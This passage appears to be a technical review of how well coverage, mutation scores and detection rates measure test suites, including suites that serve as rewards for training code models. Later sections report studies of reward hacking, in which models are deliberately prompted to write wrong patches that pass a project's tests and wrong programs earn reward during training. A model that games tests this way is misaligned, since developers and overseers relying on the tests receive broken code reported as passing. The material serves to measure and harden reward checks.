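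Harman and colleagues observe that ACH sidesteps the problem of equivalent mutants, because a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant proves that the two differ. Any equivalent mutants that ACH mistakenly keeps only waste computing time. However, ACH's figures are of little use for judging how good Meta's existing suites were, because ACH discards every mutant that those suites kill, and a mutation score needs to count them.

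*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MutGen, a system that uses PITest, a conventional mutation tool, to make the mutants and a language model to write the tests. The prompt lists the mutants that survived or that no test reached. MutGen runs the new tests, returns the failing ones to the model for repair, and can repeat the cycle with the remaining mutants.

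One of the programs checks whether a date is valid. A mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` for months with 30 days, so it rejects the first of April. When the model wasn't given the list of mutants, it tended to test day 0 or days well inside the month, and neither kind of test kills this mutant.

Wang and colleagues compared MutGen with plain prompting of the same model, Llama-3.3 70B, and with EvoSuite, on 204 Java programs:

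| Method | Score on HumanEval-Java | Score on LeetCode-Java | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% | 95.6% and 99.0% |
| Plain prompting | 77.9% | 69.9% | 96.2% and 96.3% |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% | 98.3% and 98.4% |

Coverage barely separates the three methods. For one program, model-written tests covered every line and branch and still scored 4 percent.

The repair step is suspect because it changes tests to match the program. The repair prompt has the model replace a test's expected value with the one the program returned, and change a failing `assertTrue` to `assertFalse`. This is the Regression Only Trap again. Applied to W1, the prompt would reverse a correct test for 1900. The altered test passes on W1 and kills its `!=` mutant, so the score can go up while the test becomes wrong. Wang and colleagues say that they assume the original code is correct and that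 this can lead to incorrect oracles. Their results show that the model became better at distinguishing a program from its mutants, which is useful only when the original program is correct.

### Expected values that move with the fault

Some assertions look demanding but can't fail. For example, a test might assert that `is_leap(2000)` equals `is_leap(2400)`, which is true because the calendar repeats every 400 years. The test runs code from P on both sides of the comparison, but all six mutants give the same answer for both years, so it kills none of them.

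Canedo found a more serious case in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack-shaped holding pattern whose width is twice its turn radius. The test measured the width and allowed an error of 6 percent, but it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function at the aircraft's actual speed. One mutant lowered that speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24 percent narrower. The expected width also shrank by 24 percent, so the test passed.

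If a fault multiplies the measured value *m* and the expected value *e* by the same factor *k*, their ratio stays the same:

$$\frac{m'}{e'} = \frac{km}{ke} = \frac{m}{e}$$

More inputs don't help, because both sides of the assertion change together on every input. Checked coverage doesn't help either, because the turn-radius function influences the assertion and so counts as checked.

Canedo rewrote the test to compute the expected values from published flight procedures and fixed constants. The suite then killed 21 of the module's 46 mutants instead of 12, with no new assertions. In another module, Canedo did the reverse and made a good test read its expected value from the code under test. The number of mutants killed fell from 18 to 14 out of 19.

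The same module shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Before the repair, the suite killed 26.09 percent of all 46 mutants, but 41.38 percent of the 29 that its tests reached. Redundancy also affected the score. Eight of the nine additional kills, which Canedo calls one symptom counted eight ways, came from one change to the test, and the same three tests killed all eight.

All of this evidence comes from one simulator by one author, who wrote the code and tests for the holding patterns with a language model. Canedo found six instances of expected values or test conditions taken from the code under test, in three of twelve suites, and only two of the six made the tests much worse at catching faults. Still, checking where each expected value comes from takes only a few minutes per suite and requires no mutants.

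The surviving mutants also led Canedo to a real bug. In the collision-avoidance module, 165 of 253 distinct mutants survived both the property tests and the older hand-written tests, and no test checked that two aircraft on a collision course receive opposite instructions. Canedo wrote that test, and it failed on the deployed code. When both aircraft were on final approach, the simulator issued both a climb instruction.

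## Whether coverage and mutation score predict the detection of real bugs

Much of the appeal of coverage and mutation score is that computing them requires no real bugs. Whether suites that score higher also catch more real bugs is an empirical question that researchers were already debating before language models wrote tests.

Most of the evidence on real bugs comes from old bug fixes. Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects, includes a buggy and a fixed version of the program for each bug. A suite detects the bug if some test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Researchers score many suites and calculate how closely the scores follow detection, often with Pearson's *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. By a common convention, values under 0.4 are weak, values from 0.4 to 0.7 are moderate, and values above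 0.7 are strong.

### The dispute over suite size

Test suites with more tests tend to cover more code, kill more mutants and catch more bugs. Coverage and mutation score could therefore correlate with bug detection solely because of suite size.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this possibility in five large Java programs. From each program's own tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10 tests, and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. This gave 31,000 suites, whose effectiveness they measured by the detection of mutants rather than real bugs.

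They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair of suites the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. Across suites of all sizes, τ between coverage and the share of mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower. It fell from about 0.85 to almost zero for Joda-Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the share of mutants killed no better than statement coverage did.

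Some of the remaining correlation is unavoidable, because a suite can't kill a mutant in code it never runs. When Inozemtseva and Holmes counted only the mutants in code each suite ran, the correlation among suites of the same size was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, it was negative even when suites of all sizes were pooled, because some tests ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

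Killing mutants also differs from catching bugs. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs and made 480 pairs of test suites from the developers' tests. The suites in each pair differed by one new or modified test, which exposed the bug. That test raised the mutation score in 362 pairs but statement coverage in only 222.

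When the test that exposed the bug covered no new statements, it usually had little effect on the mutation score. Of these 258 tests, 40 percent killed no new mutants and another 45 percent killed only one to three. In a class with 500 mutants, one extra kill raises the score by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the test responsible may be the only one in the suite that exposes the bug.

For 95 of the 357 bugs, no test that exposed the bug killed a new mutant. Just and colleagues traced 32 of these to weak or missing mutation operators, such as one that would swap two arguments of a method call. For the other 63 bugs, about 17 percent of the total, they found no obvious operator that could imitate the mistake. In 37 of those cases, the fix was to change or rewrite the algorithm. In another case, the program checked whether `u` or `v` was zero by checking whether `u * v` was zero. This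 check fails if both are 32-bit integers equal to 65,536, because their product overflows to 0.

The team also generated 35,141 suites with older tools such as EvoSuite. They compared suites that caught a bug with suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could test this way, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores.

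Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues did control for the number of tests in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), using 231 of the same bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. For each bug, they pooled the available tests and drew 10,000 random suites of each size. The correlation between mutation score and detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite sizes varied, but roughly between 0.05 and 0.20 when all suites had the same size.

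The leap-year example shows how this can happen. Suite C has four tests, for 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, and each non-empty selection of them is a possible suite, which gives 15. W2 serves as the real bug. It wrongly treats 2000 as a non-leap year, so only suites that test 2000 catch it. The mutants are the five killable ones of program P.

| Suites | Average kills if the suite catches W2 | Average kills if it misses W2 | *r* |
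|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test (4 suites) | 2.00 | 2.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 tests (6 suites) | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0 |
| 3 tests (4 suites) | 4.67 | 4.00 | 0.58 |
| All 15 suites | 4.00 | 3.14 | 0.42 |

Across all 15 suites, those with higher mutation scores are more likely to catch the bug. Among suites of two tests, the score is unrelated to whether they catch it. For example, the pair 2024 and 2000 and the pair 2024 and 1900 each kill four mutants, but only the first pair catches W2, while the second catches W1.

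Mutants were still useful despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top tenth of the suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites improved detection by an average of 11 percent for the Java bugs and 46 percent for the C bugs. There was no significant improvement for 40 percent of the Java bugs.

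One reason for the weak correlation is that most mutants have little to do with any particular bug. Papadakis and colleagues found that for most bugs, at least one mutant imitated the bug very well, but such mutants made up less than 1 percent of the total. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 2 percent of killable mutants led to tests that revealed the bug, although the other 98 percent also count toward the score.

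Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, reject holding suite size fixed in experiments. They say size is not a confounder (an outside factor that distorts the relationship between test adequacy and fault detection), and they call sorting random suites by size unrealistic. Developers often write one test per function or use case, so the number of tests and the coverage grow together. For example, a developer who has tested a leap-year function with 2024 and 2023 adds 2000 because the rule for years divisible by 400 is still untested, rather than choosing a year at random.

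Suite size still matters when comparing two ways of choosing tests. In data from Chen and colleagues, suites built to kill every mutant caught more bugs than suites built to cover all the code, but they also had many more tests. To attribute the difference to the mutants, one has to show that the same number of tests chosen by coverage, or at random, would have caught fewer bugs.

Chen and colleagues also review a study by Gopinath and others, which found a strong correlation between coverage and mutant kills and found that suite size added nothing to the prediction. This seems to contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes, but both results can be right because Gopinath's group compared 250 projects with one another, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same project. Results for tests written by language models differ in a similar way.

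### Thirteen model settings and 318 buggy methods

Zhao and colleagues repeated the older experiments with tests written by language models. They selected 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a buggy and a fixed version and at least one developer-written test that exposes the bug. Eleven models wrote the tests, and two of them were run both with and without reasoning before the answer, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for the buggy version and one for the fixed version of every method. This produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

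The main results are for suites that the models wrote after seeing the fixed version, as they would for regression testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated each setting's average score and the share of bugs it caught, then measured the correlation between the two across the 13 settings. They then repeated the calculation with a fixed number of tests drawn at random from each suite.

| Average score | *r* with all tests | *r* with 10 tests per suite |
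|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.493 (not significant) | 0.532 (not significant) |

Branch coverage and the raw mutation score ranked the settings about equally well, although coverage needs only a single run of the tests and the mutation score needs thousands of runs on mutants. Kendall's τ was 0.761 for both, so each score put roughly 69 of the 78 possible pairs of settings in the same order as the number of bugs caught. The normalized score may have done worse because it ignores code that the tests never reach, and the settings may have differed in how much code their tests reached.

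With only 13 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.861 extends from about 0.59 to 0.96. Even this interval assumes that the 13 settings are independent, although two of the models appear twice. When Zhao and colleagues gave long methods more weight by adding up the branches of all methods instead of averaging the methods' percentages, the correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.542 and was no longer significant.

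Within each setting, they also repeatedly drew 100 suites, each for a different method, and compared the draws with one another. The correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. Mutation score also correlated weakly with detection in every setting.

Suite size mattered much less than in the older experiments. Its correlation with bug detection was about 0.4 across settings and was not significant. Limiting suites to 3 tests lowered the correlation between branch coverage and bug detection to 0.679, but limiting them to 5 or 10 tests hardly changed it.

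Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how the suites were created. In the older experiments, a suite of 100 tests drawn from a whole project almost inevitably ran more of the program than a suite of 10. Here, each suite tested one method, and the model decided how many tests to write. If a complicated method gets 15 tests and a simple one gets 5, the longer suite isn't necessarily more thorough.

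### When the model sees the buggy code

Coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, both across settings and within them, when the models saw the buggy version of the code. They would see that version if someone wanted tests to find an existing bug.

One reason is that a model can choose an input that exposes a bug but then assert the buggy code's wrong answer, as in the test for `StringUtils.equals` described earlier (bug Lang-14 in Defects4J).

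This test runs the faulty line, so it raises coverage as much as a good test would. But it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, while a good test would do the reverse.

Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores in this setting. Mutation analysis can't start with a failing test, so they would have had to throw out the tests that expose the bug.

### Comparing models and comparing suites

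The same data can produce a correlation of 0.86 across settings and one below 0.2 within a setting, because averaging over many methods removes most of the chance variation in individual suites.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the average coverage of different models varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Their average detection rates vary by the same amount, and the two averages go together perfectly. Individual suites vary much more. Their coverage deviates from the model's average by 25 points, and detection, which is either 0 or 100 percent for a single bug, deviates by about 49. Suppose also that these individual deviations are unrelated, so that coverage is useless for telling one model's suites apart. If each model's results are averages over *n* methods, the correlation across models is

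$$r_n = \frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 25^2/n}} \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 49^2/n}}$$

The correlation (*r*) between coverage and real-bug detection is 0.02 with one method per model and 0.84 with 318. Coverage would then rank the models well but be almost useless for choosing between two suites.

In training on programming tasks, each task's suite alone determines the reward that the policy (the model in training) gets for that task, so a good suite for one task can't make up for a bad suite for another. Knowing that one of two candidate suites for a task comes from the better test writer helps a developer only a little in choosing between them.

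Suppose one model's suites catch 50 percent of bugs, another's catch 40 percent, and their successes are independent. On any single task, there is a 30 percent chance that only the better model's suite catches the bug and a 20 percent chance that only the other one does. Otherwise, both catch it or both miss it. Over 318 tasks, however, the better model has a more than 99 percent chance of catching more bugs in total.

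The comparisons within a setting don't quite match the developer's problem either. Each setting produced only one suite for each version of a method, so two suites from the same setting always tested different methods. Some methods may be easy to cover but contain a subtle bug, which alone would weaken the correlation. The closest evidence on rival suites for the same code comes from Just and colleagues and from Papadakis and colleagues, who compared suites bug by bug. In their data, suites with much higher mutation scores tended to catch more bugs, but small differences between suites of equal size were mostly noise.

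Zhao and colleagues counted a bug as detected if at least one test in the suite exposed it, whatever the other tests did. In a reward suite, however, a program must pass every test. A suite with one excellent test and one invalid assertion could therefore count as a success in their experiment but give zero reward to correct programs.

### Mutants compared with mistakes that models make

The bugs in Defects4J come from developers maintaining large programs. A reward suite has to catch the mistakes a language model makes when it writes a solution from scratch, and mutants may or may not resemble those mistakes.

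*QTestBench* (Terki, Innan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well tests detect mutants and real bugs, using short programs for quantum computers. Eight tasks came from the QHack programming challenges and ten from Qiskit HumanEval, a benchmark based on IBM's quantum software. Five language models wrote tests for each task. The team ran these tests on wrong solutions written by language models and on mutants of a correct reference solution. In both cases, they used the benchmark's official checker to identify the wrong programs.

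| Test writer | QHack: wrong solutions rejected | QHack: mutants rejected | QHack: reference accepted | Qiskit: wrong solutions rejected | Qiskit: mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 83% | 88% | 65% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 75% | 42% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 67% | 96% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 71% | 83% | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50% | 50% | 37% | 85% | 56% |

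The two detection rates on QHack are almost identical, which is encouraging but may partly reflect how much the tests differed. A third of the test files were supposed to check only that a program had the required functions, without running its circuit. Such tests let most wrong answers through, whether a tool or a model made the mistake. Other test files compared the program's output with official answers included in the prompt, which can catch many kinds of mistake. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about subtle bugs. The sample was also small, with at most three mutants per task.

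On Qiskit HumanEval, the tests rejected far fewer mutants than wrong solutions. (The paper's text gives a range of 45 to 60 percent for wrong solutions, but its results table gives 65 to 85 percent.) The models produced no wrong solutions for three of the ten tasks, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. But most of the gap comes from two other tasks, where the tests rejected 73 and 87 percent of the wrong solutions and no mutants. On the remaining five tasks, the averages were close, at 71 percent for wrong solutions and 66 percent for mutants.

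Even so, on each benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order whether their tests were scored against mutants or wrong solutions. Again, an average over tasks was good enough to rank test writers, but the result for an individual task could be completely wrong.

The ranking by detection is also misleading because tests that reject nearly every program will reject most wrong ones. Qwen3-Coder had the highest detection rate on Qiskit, but its tests accepted the correct reference solution only 30 percent of the time, tied for the lowest rate. On one QHack challenge, a DeepSeek V3.2 suite rejected every wrong solution and also the correct human solution. On another, a GPT-5.4 suite allowed an error of only 0.0001 and failed a correct program whose outputs were slightly outside that limit.

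Testing methods don't always rank the same on mutants as on real bugs, either. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight methods of ordering tests to find bugs early. The methods looked about 20 percent better on mutants than on 357 real bugs. With trivial and redundant mutants removed, they looked about 3 percent worse on mutants than on the real bugs. In some programs, the method that ranked best on mutants was not the best on real bugs.

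Mutants can reasonably stand in for real bugs when comparing test writers over hundreds of functions whose original code is known to be correct. Branch coverage may work as well for this comparison with less computation. Mutants are also useful for improving a single suite, because a surviving mutant can point to a missing check even if the overall mutation score is a poor predictor of real bug detection. They are a bad substitute for real bugs when the code may already be wrong, or when the likely mistake is a wrong algorithm rather than a wrong operator. A small difference in mutation score is also not a good reason to choose one reward suite over another for the same task. Running both suites on actual wrong answers to that task is a more direct test.

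## Choosing the wrong programs on which a suite is scored

Suite C rejects all four wrong leap-year programs, so its detection rate on them is 100 percent. It accepts the two wrong programs introduced since then. One returns `True` only for 2000 and 2024, and the other is program P with the 4 in its last line changed to a 2. Suite C's detection rate is 67 percent on a pool of all six programs and 0 on a pool of only the last two, so a detection rate depends on the program pool as well as the suite.

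### Weighting by the policy's own mistakes

Suppose a pool contains 90 crude wrong programs, such as W4, and 10 subtle ones, such as W2. A suite that rejects all the crude programs and half of the subtle ones detects 95 percent of the pool.

Now suppose half of a policy's errors are subtle. The same suite detects all of the crude errors but only half of the subtle ones, or 75 percent overall. One in four of the policy's wrong programs would earn a reward, instead of one in twenty.

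If *w*ₖ is the share of the policy's wrong programs that are of kind *k*, and *d*ₖ is the suite's detection rate on that kind, then

$$\text{detection rate for the policy} = \sum_k w_k\, d_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The pool in the example gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the policy gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A sample of programs from the policy already gives each kind of error the right weight, because common mistakes appear more often. The errors therefore don't have to be sorted into kinds. But removing duplicates from the sample, a normal step in cleaning data, also removes these weights.

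Even a small sample of answers can help predict which tasks will reward wrong programs during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per task from a model before training it on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang flagged the answers that passed those tests but failed a larger set of about 105 tests per task. The tasks with the most flagged answers were largely the ones where such programs were later rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

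The weights are valid only for the policy that produced the sample, and training is supposed to change the policy. If the policy in the example stops making crude mistakes, all its remaining errors are subtle and the detection rate falls to 50 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, notes that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study it cites, the detection rate of a checker that worked without reference answers fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model it was checking got stronger.

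### Five sources of wrong programs

Most published detection rates use wrong programs from somewhere other than the policy.

| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Variety | Is the label "wrong" reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded bugs | Real mistakes, mostly by people maintaining large programs | Often high, since the bugs got past developers | Few per program | Yes, each bug has a known fix |
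| Rejected contest submissions | Real attempts to solve a task from scratch | Mostly low, with some hard cases | Many programs, much repetition | Yes, if the official tests are good |
| Failed samples from models | Highest, if they come from the policy | Varies with the model | Mistakes tend to cluster | Only as good as the checker that labelled them |
| Rule-made mutants | Small slips, seldom a wrong algorithm | Mixed, with many trivial ones | Limited by the list of operators | Mostly, apart from equivalent mutants |
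| Programs written to pass the tests | Low, unless the policy also learns to cheat | High | Depends on the attacker | Doubtful, since some turn out to be correct |

Recorded bugs have the best labels but are scarce. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by people and by models on 29 bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of bugs from Python projects. With so few bugs, each one changes the detection rate by 3.4 percentage points, and a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. Human bugs also include only some of the mistakes models make. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found common human mistakes in code by the model Codex, and another that found ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from human bugs.

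Faulty programs written by models can be hard for tests to catch. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, which used faulty programs from five models, the generated tests detected at most about 30 percent of the faults, even with inputs that triggered them and an explicit specification for writing the oracles. The low rate reflects weak oracles as much as the difficulty of the programs.

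It is also difficult to establish that these samples are wrong. If a stricter suite is used to label them, any invalid assertion in that suite mislabels correct programs as wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a program earned reward during training but failed the larger test set, and found that the program was verifiably wrong in only about 48 percent of them. Scoring a suite on such programs without an audit could penalize it for accepting correct code.

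For mutants, the main doubt is how much they resemble real bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes several ways to measure this, including the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant with the tests that fail on the bug:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{\text{tests that fail on both}}{\sqrt{\text{tests that fail on the mutant} \times \text{tests that fail on the bug}}}$$

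Under suite C, the mutant of P that changes `return True` to `return False` fails only the test for 2000, as does W2, so their coefficient is 1. The mutant that changes `return False` to `return True` fails only the test for 1900, while W4 fails the tests for 1900 and 2023, so their coefficient is 1/√2, or about 0.71. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), mutants written by language models resemble real faults more closely than mutants generated by rules, but fewer of them compile and more are duplicates.

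Realistic-looking mutants can still be a poor substitute for a model's actual errors. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) turned records of developers working with coding agents into benchmark tasks. For each task, a model wrote mutants of the reference solution, each breaking exactly one requirement. The final test suite had to reject every mutant, so its detection rate on them was 100 percent by construction.

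The team then ran suites for 30 tasks on patches by two other models, and a third model judged which patches were wrong. The suites accepted 24 percent of one model's wrong patches (9 of 37) and 30 percent of the other's (12 of 40). The first suites for these tasks had needed revision, so the tasks may not be typical. Those first drafts, not yet checked against the mutants, accepted only 3 and 5 of the same wrong patches but also rejected most of the correct ones.

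### Many submissions, few kinds of mistake

Contest sites hold huge numbers of rejected programs, but a thousand rejected programs don't contain a thousand different mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, measure the repetition with failure signatures. A signature is a row of digits with one digit for each official test, 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. If suite C were the official suite, the four wrong leap-year programs would have these signatures:

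| Program | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

W1 and W3 have the same signature, so one of them is redundant. The method keeps as many programs as the rank of this table, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a combination of the others. The rank here is 3, so the pool would be W2, W4 and either W1 or W3. If several selections are possible, the method looks for one whose programs have few failed tests in common.

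Luo and colleagues also removed programs that failed more than 80 percent of the official tests, since almost any suite rejects those. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, contains 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, under 2 percent of the submissions they started with.

A suite's score depended heavily on which wrong programs it was tested against. For 100 problems, a model wrote programs that generate test inputs, and a correct solution was used to compute the expected outputs. The resulting suites rejected nearly 100 percent of all the wrong submissions but just over 50 percent of the selected ones. Drawing 20 wrong programs at random gave about the same high scores as using all of them, which is to be expected, because a random sample repeats the common mistakes in the same proportions. Using five hard programs per problem gave low scores but left out many kinds of mistake, since some problems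 have nearly 30 kinds.

The lower figure ignores how common each mistake is, because it counts only one program per pattern. It shows how many kinds of mistake a suite catches, but the detection rate for a policy that mostly makes the common mistakes might be closer to 100 percent. The signatures also can't separate programs that get the same results on the official tests. W1 and W3 share a signature but give different answers for 2022, so adding that input as a fifth test would separate them.

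### TCGBench and SAGA

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the repetition in its pool but adds a second measure that is less affected by it. Its benchmark, TCGBench, has 1,840 recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Each comes with about 37 human submissions that the site rejected for a wrong answer or for taking too long. The main comparison uses a subset, TCGBench-Lite, of 270 problems with about 41 wrong submissions each.

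The first measure is the detection rate. The second is verifier accuracy, the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program. If a suite misses one of 41 wrong programs for a problem, its detection rate falls only slightly, but the problem no longer counts toward its verifier accuracy.

They also built a test generator, SAGA. It gives a language model ten correct human solutions to a problem, along with pairs in which somebody's rejected program is followed by the same person's corrected version. The model writes scripts that produce test inputs and check that the inputs obey the rules of the problem. A correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. With 50 tests per problem and the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, the results on TCGBench-Lite were:

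| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, an earlier method | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct solution | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

At a detection rate of 90.62 percent, about 4 of the 41 wrong programs for an average problem pass the suite. If each wrong program had the same independent chance of passing, only about 2 percent of problems would have no misses. The actual share was almost 33 percent, so the misses must be concentrated in some problems. Repeated mistakes would have this effect. If ten programs fail only on the same special case, a suite catches all ten or none, depending on whether it tests that case. Some problems are also harder to test than others. SAGA's verifier accuracy was 55.59 percent on easy problems and 25.06 percent on hard ones.

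Ten copies of the same mistake lower verifier accuracy no more than one copy does. But verifier accuracy depends on the size of the pool, because adding wrong programs can lower it but never raise it. It is a reasonable measure if the concern is that a policy will eventually find any gap in the tests. The weighted detection rate is better for estimating how many of the policy's current mistakes would be rewarded.

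SAGA's score may be somewhat inflated, because the rejected programs it analyzes come from the same collection on which it is scored. A version given only the correct solutions had a detection rate of 88.00 percent and a verifier accuracy of 26.05 percent.

Simply adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less. Ma and colleagues model this with *p*, the average chance that one test detects an error, and *ρ*, the average correlation between tests. A suite of *n* tests then works roughly like a smaller number of independent ones:

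$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{detection rate} \approx 1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1, 50 tests are worth about 8.5 independent ones and detect 85 percent of errors. An unlimited number of tests would detect only 89 percent. The model is rough, but the measured detection rates for random inputs also leveled off.

Repetition seems to be worse among programs written by models. When Ma and colleagues plotted the error patterns, the models' errors formed a tight cluster, while human errors were widely scattered. Suites built mainly from model-generated data also missed human bugs more often than model bugs, which the team considers a serious defect. This matters less for a reward suite, provided the policy makes the mistakes that such suites catch. Clustering poses another risk, however, because one missing test could let through a large share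 of the policy's errors.

### Inputs that break accepted programs

A wrong program that passes the current suite is useful because it shows that a test is missing. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 such programs from CodeContests+, a dataset of programming-contest problems. Each had passed the dataset's tests although its official verdict was "wrong".

CodeHacker is a language-model agent that reads one of these programs and looks for an input that breaks it. It can run the program on small trial inputs, calculate where a number might overflow, and write code that generates very large inputs. An attack counts as successful under three conditions:

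- The input obeys the rules of the problem.
- The reference solution handles it correctly.
- The program under attack fails on it.

The expected outputs come from the reference solution, so the agent can't win by making up a wrong one. But it depends on a separate program, the validator, to detect illegal inputs. Before the attacks begin, the agent therefore tests the validator on illegal inputs that look legal and on unusual but legal ones, and repairs the validator if it misclassifies any. People had to help with this preparation for fewer than 5 percent of the problems.

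The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.83 percent of the programs. With its reasoning turned off, it broke only 23.76 percent, which suggests that finding inputs that break them requires analyzing the code.

Adding the successful inputs to the suites for 2,000 problems raised the detection rate from 85.72 to 96.31 percent on problems with ordinary output comparison. On problems that need a special checking program, for instance because several answers are correct, it rose from 84.04 to 96.05 percent. The suites accepted about a quarter as many wrong programs as before. The acceptance rate for programs labelled correct fell by less than 0.3 points, which the team attributes to hidden bugs in those programs.

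These gains come partly from measuring the detection rate on the same dataset that the attacked programs come from. Exposing a new wrong program may require an input that nobody has looked for yet.

How often a mistake occurs also matters. One part of CodeHacker attacks programs that compare texts by their hashes, which are numbers calculated from the texts. It constructs two different texts with the same hash, and it broke every program it was used on. But only about 0.4 percent of the submissions used the vulnerable technique. If a policy used it equally rarely, these tests could hardly change the weighted detection rate.

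### Patches written to pass the tests

An attacker can also leave the tests alone and write a wrong program that passes them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this with 49 tasks from two of the twelve Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues. For each task, a model has to write a patch that passes the project's tests.

The attacking model saw the issue, the tests that the patch had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan ran the patches in each task's own software environment and checked every one that passed in two stages:

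1. A text comparison removed patches that were the same as the reference apart from spacing, comments and similar trivia.
2. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran it twice with the reference patch, discarding any input whose result varied, and once with the candidate. A candidate counted as wrong if any remaining result differed.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent) accepted a wrong patch. Without the two checks, the rate would have been 28.6 percent, because it would have included three more tasks that accepted only copies of the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate on the same tests averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

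The stronger attacker's success rate fell to 32.0 percent when it couldn't see the reference patch, a condition closer to a policy's situation in training. Of its 91 passing "exploits" in these runs, 28 (31 percent) were accidentally the reference fix, compared with 4 percent when it could see the patch. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one, although the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

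A patch that gives a different result isn't always wrong, since the issue may leave some behavior unspecified. The rates were 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. However, testing 6 to 12 inputs can easily miss a real difference.

All these figures are shares of tasks with at least one successful attack, so they resemble verifier accuracy more than a detection rate. They don't show how often tests accept a wrong patch from a model that is honestly trying to fix the issue. To investigate that, Rajan examined 873 patches that were included in the training data of a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, because they had passed their tasks' tests. On inputs described in the issue, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference, and a model reviewing those cases judged 6.9 percent of all the patches to be wrong.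 The share rose to 10.5 percent when patches that a second reviewing model judged wrong were included. The tasks differ from the 49 in the attack, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that far more tasks can be cheated deliberately than are passed with a wrong patch by a model making an honest attempt.

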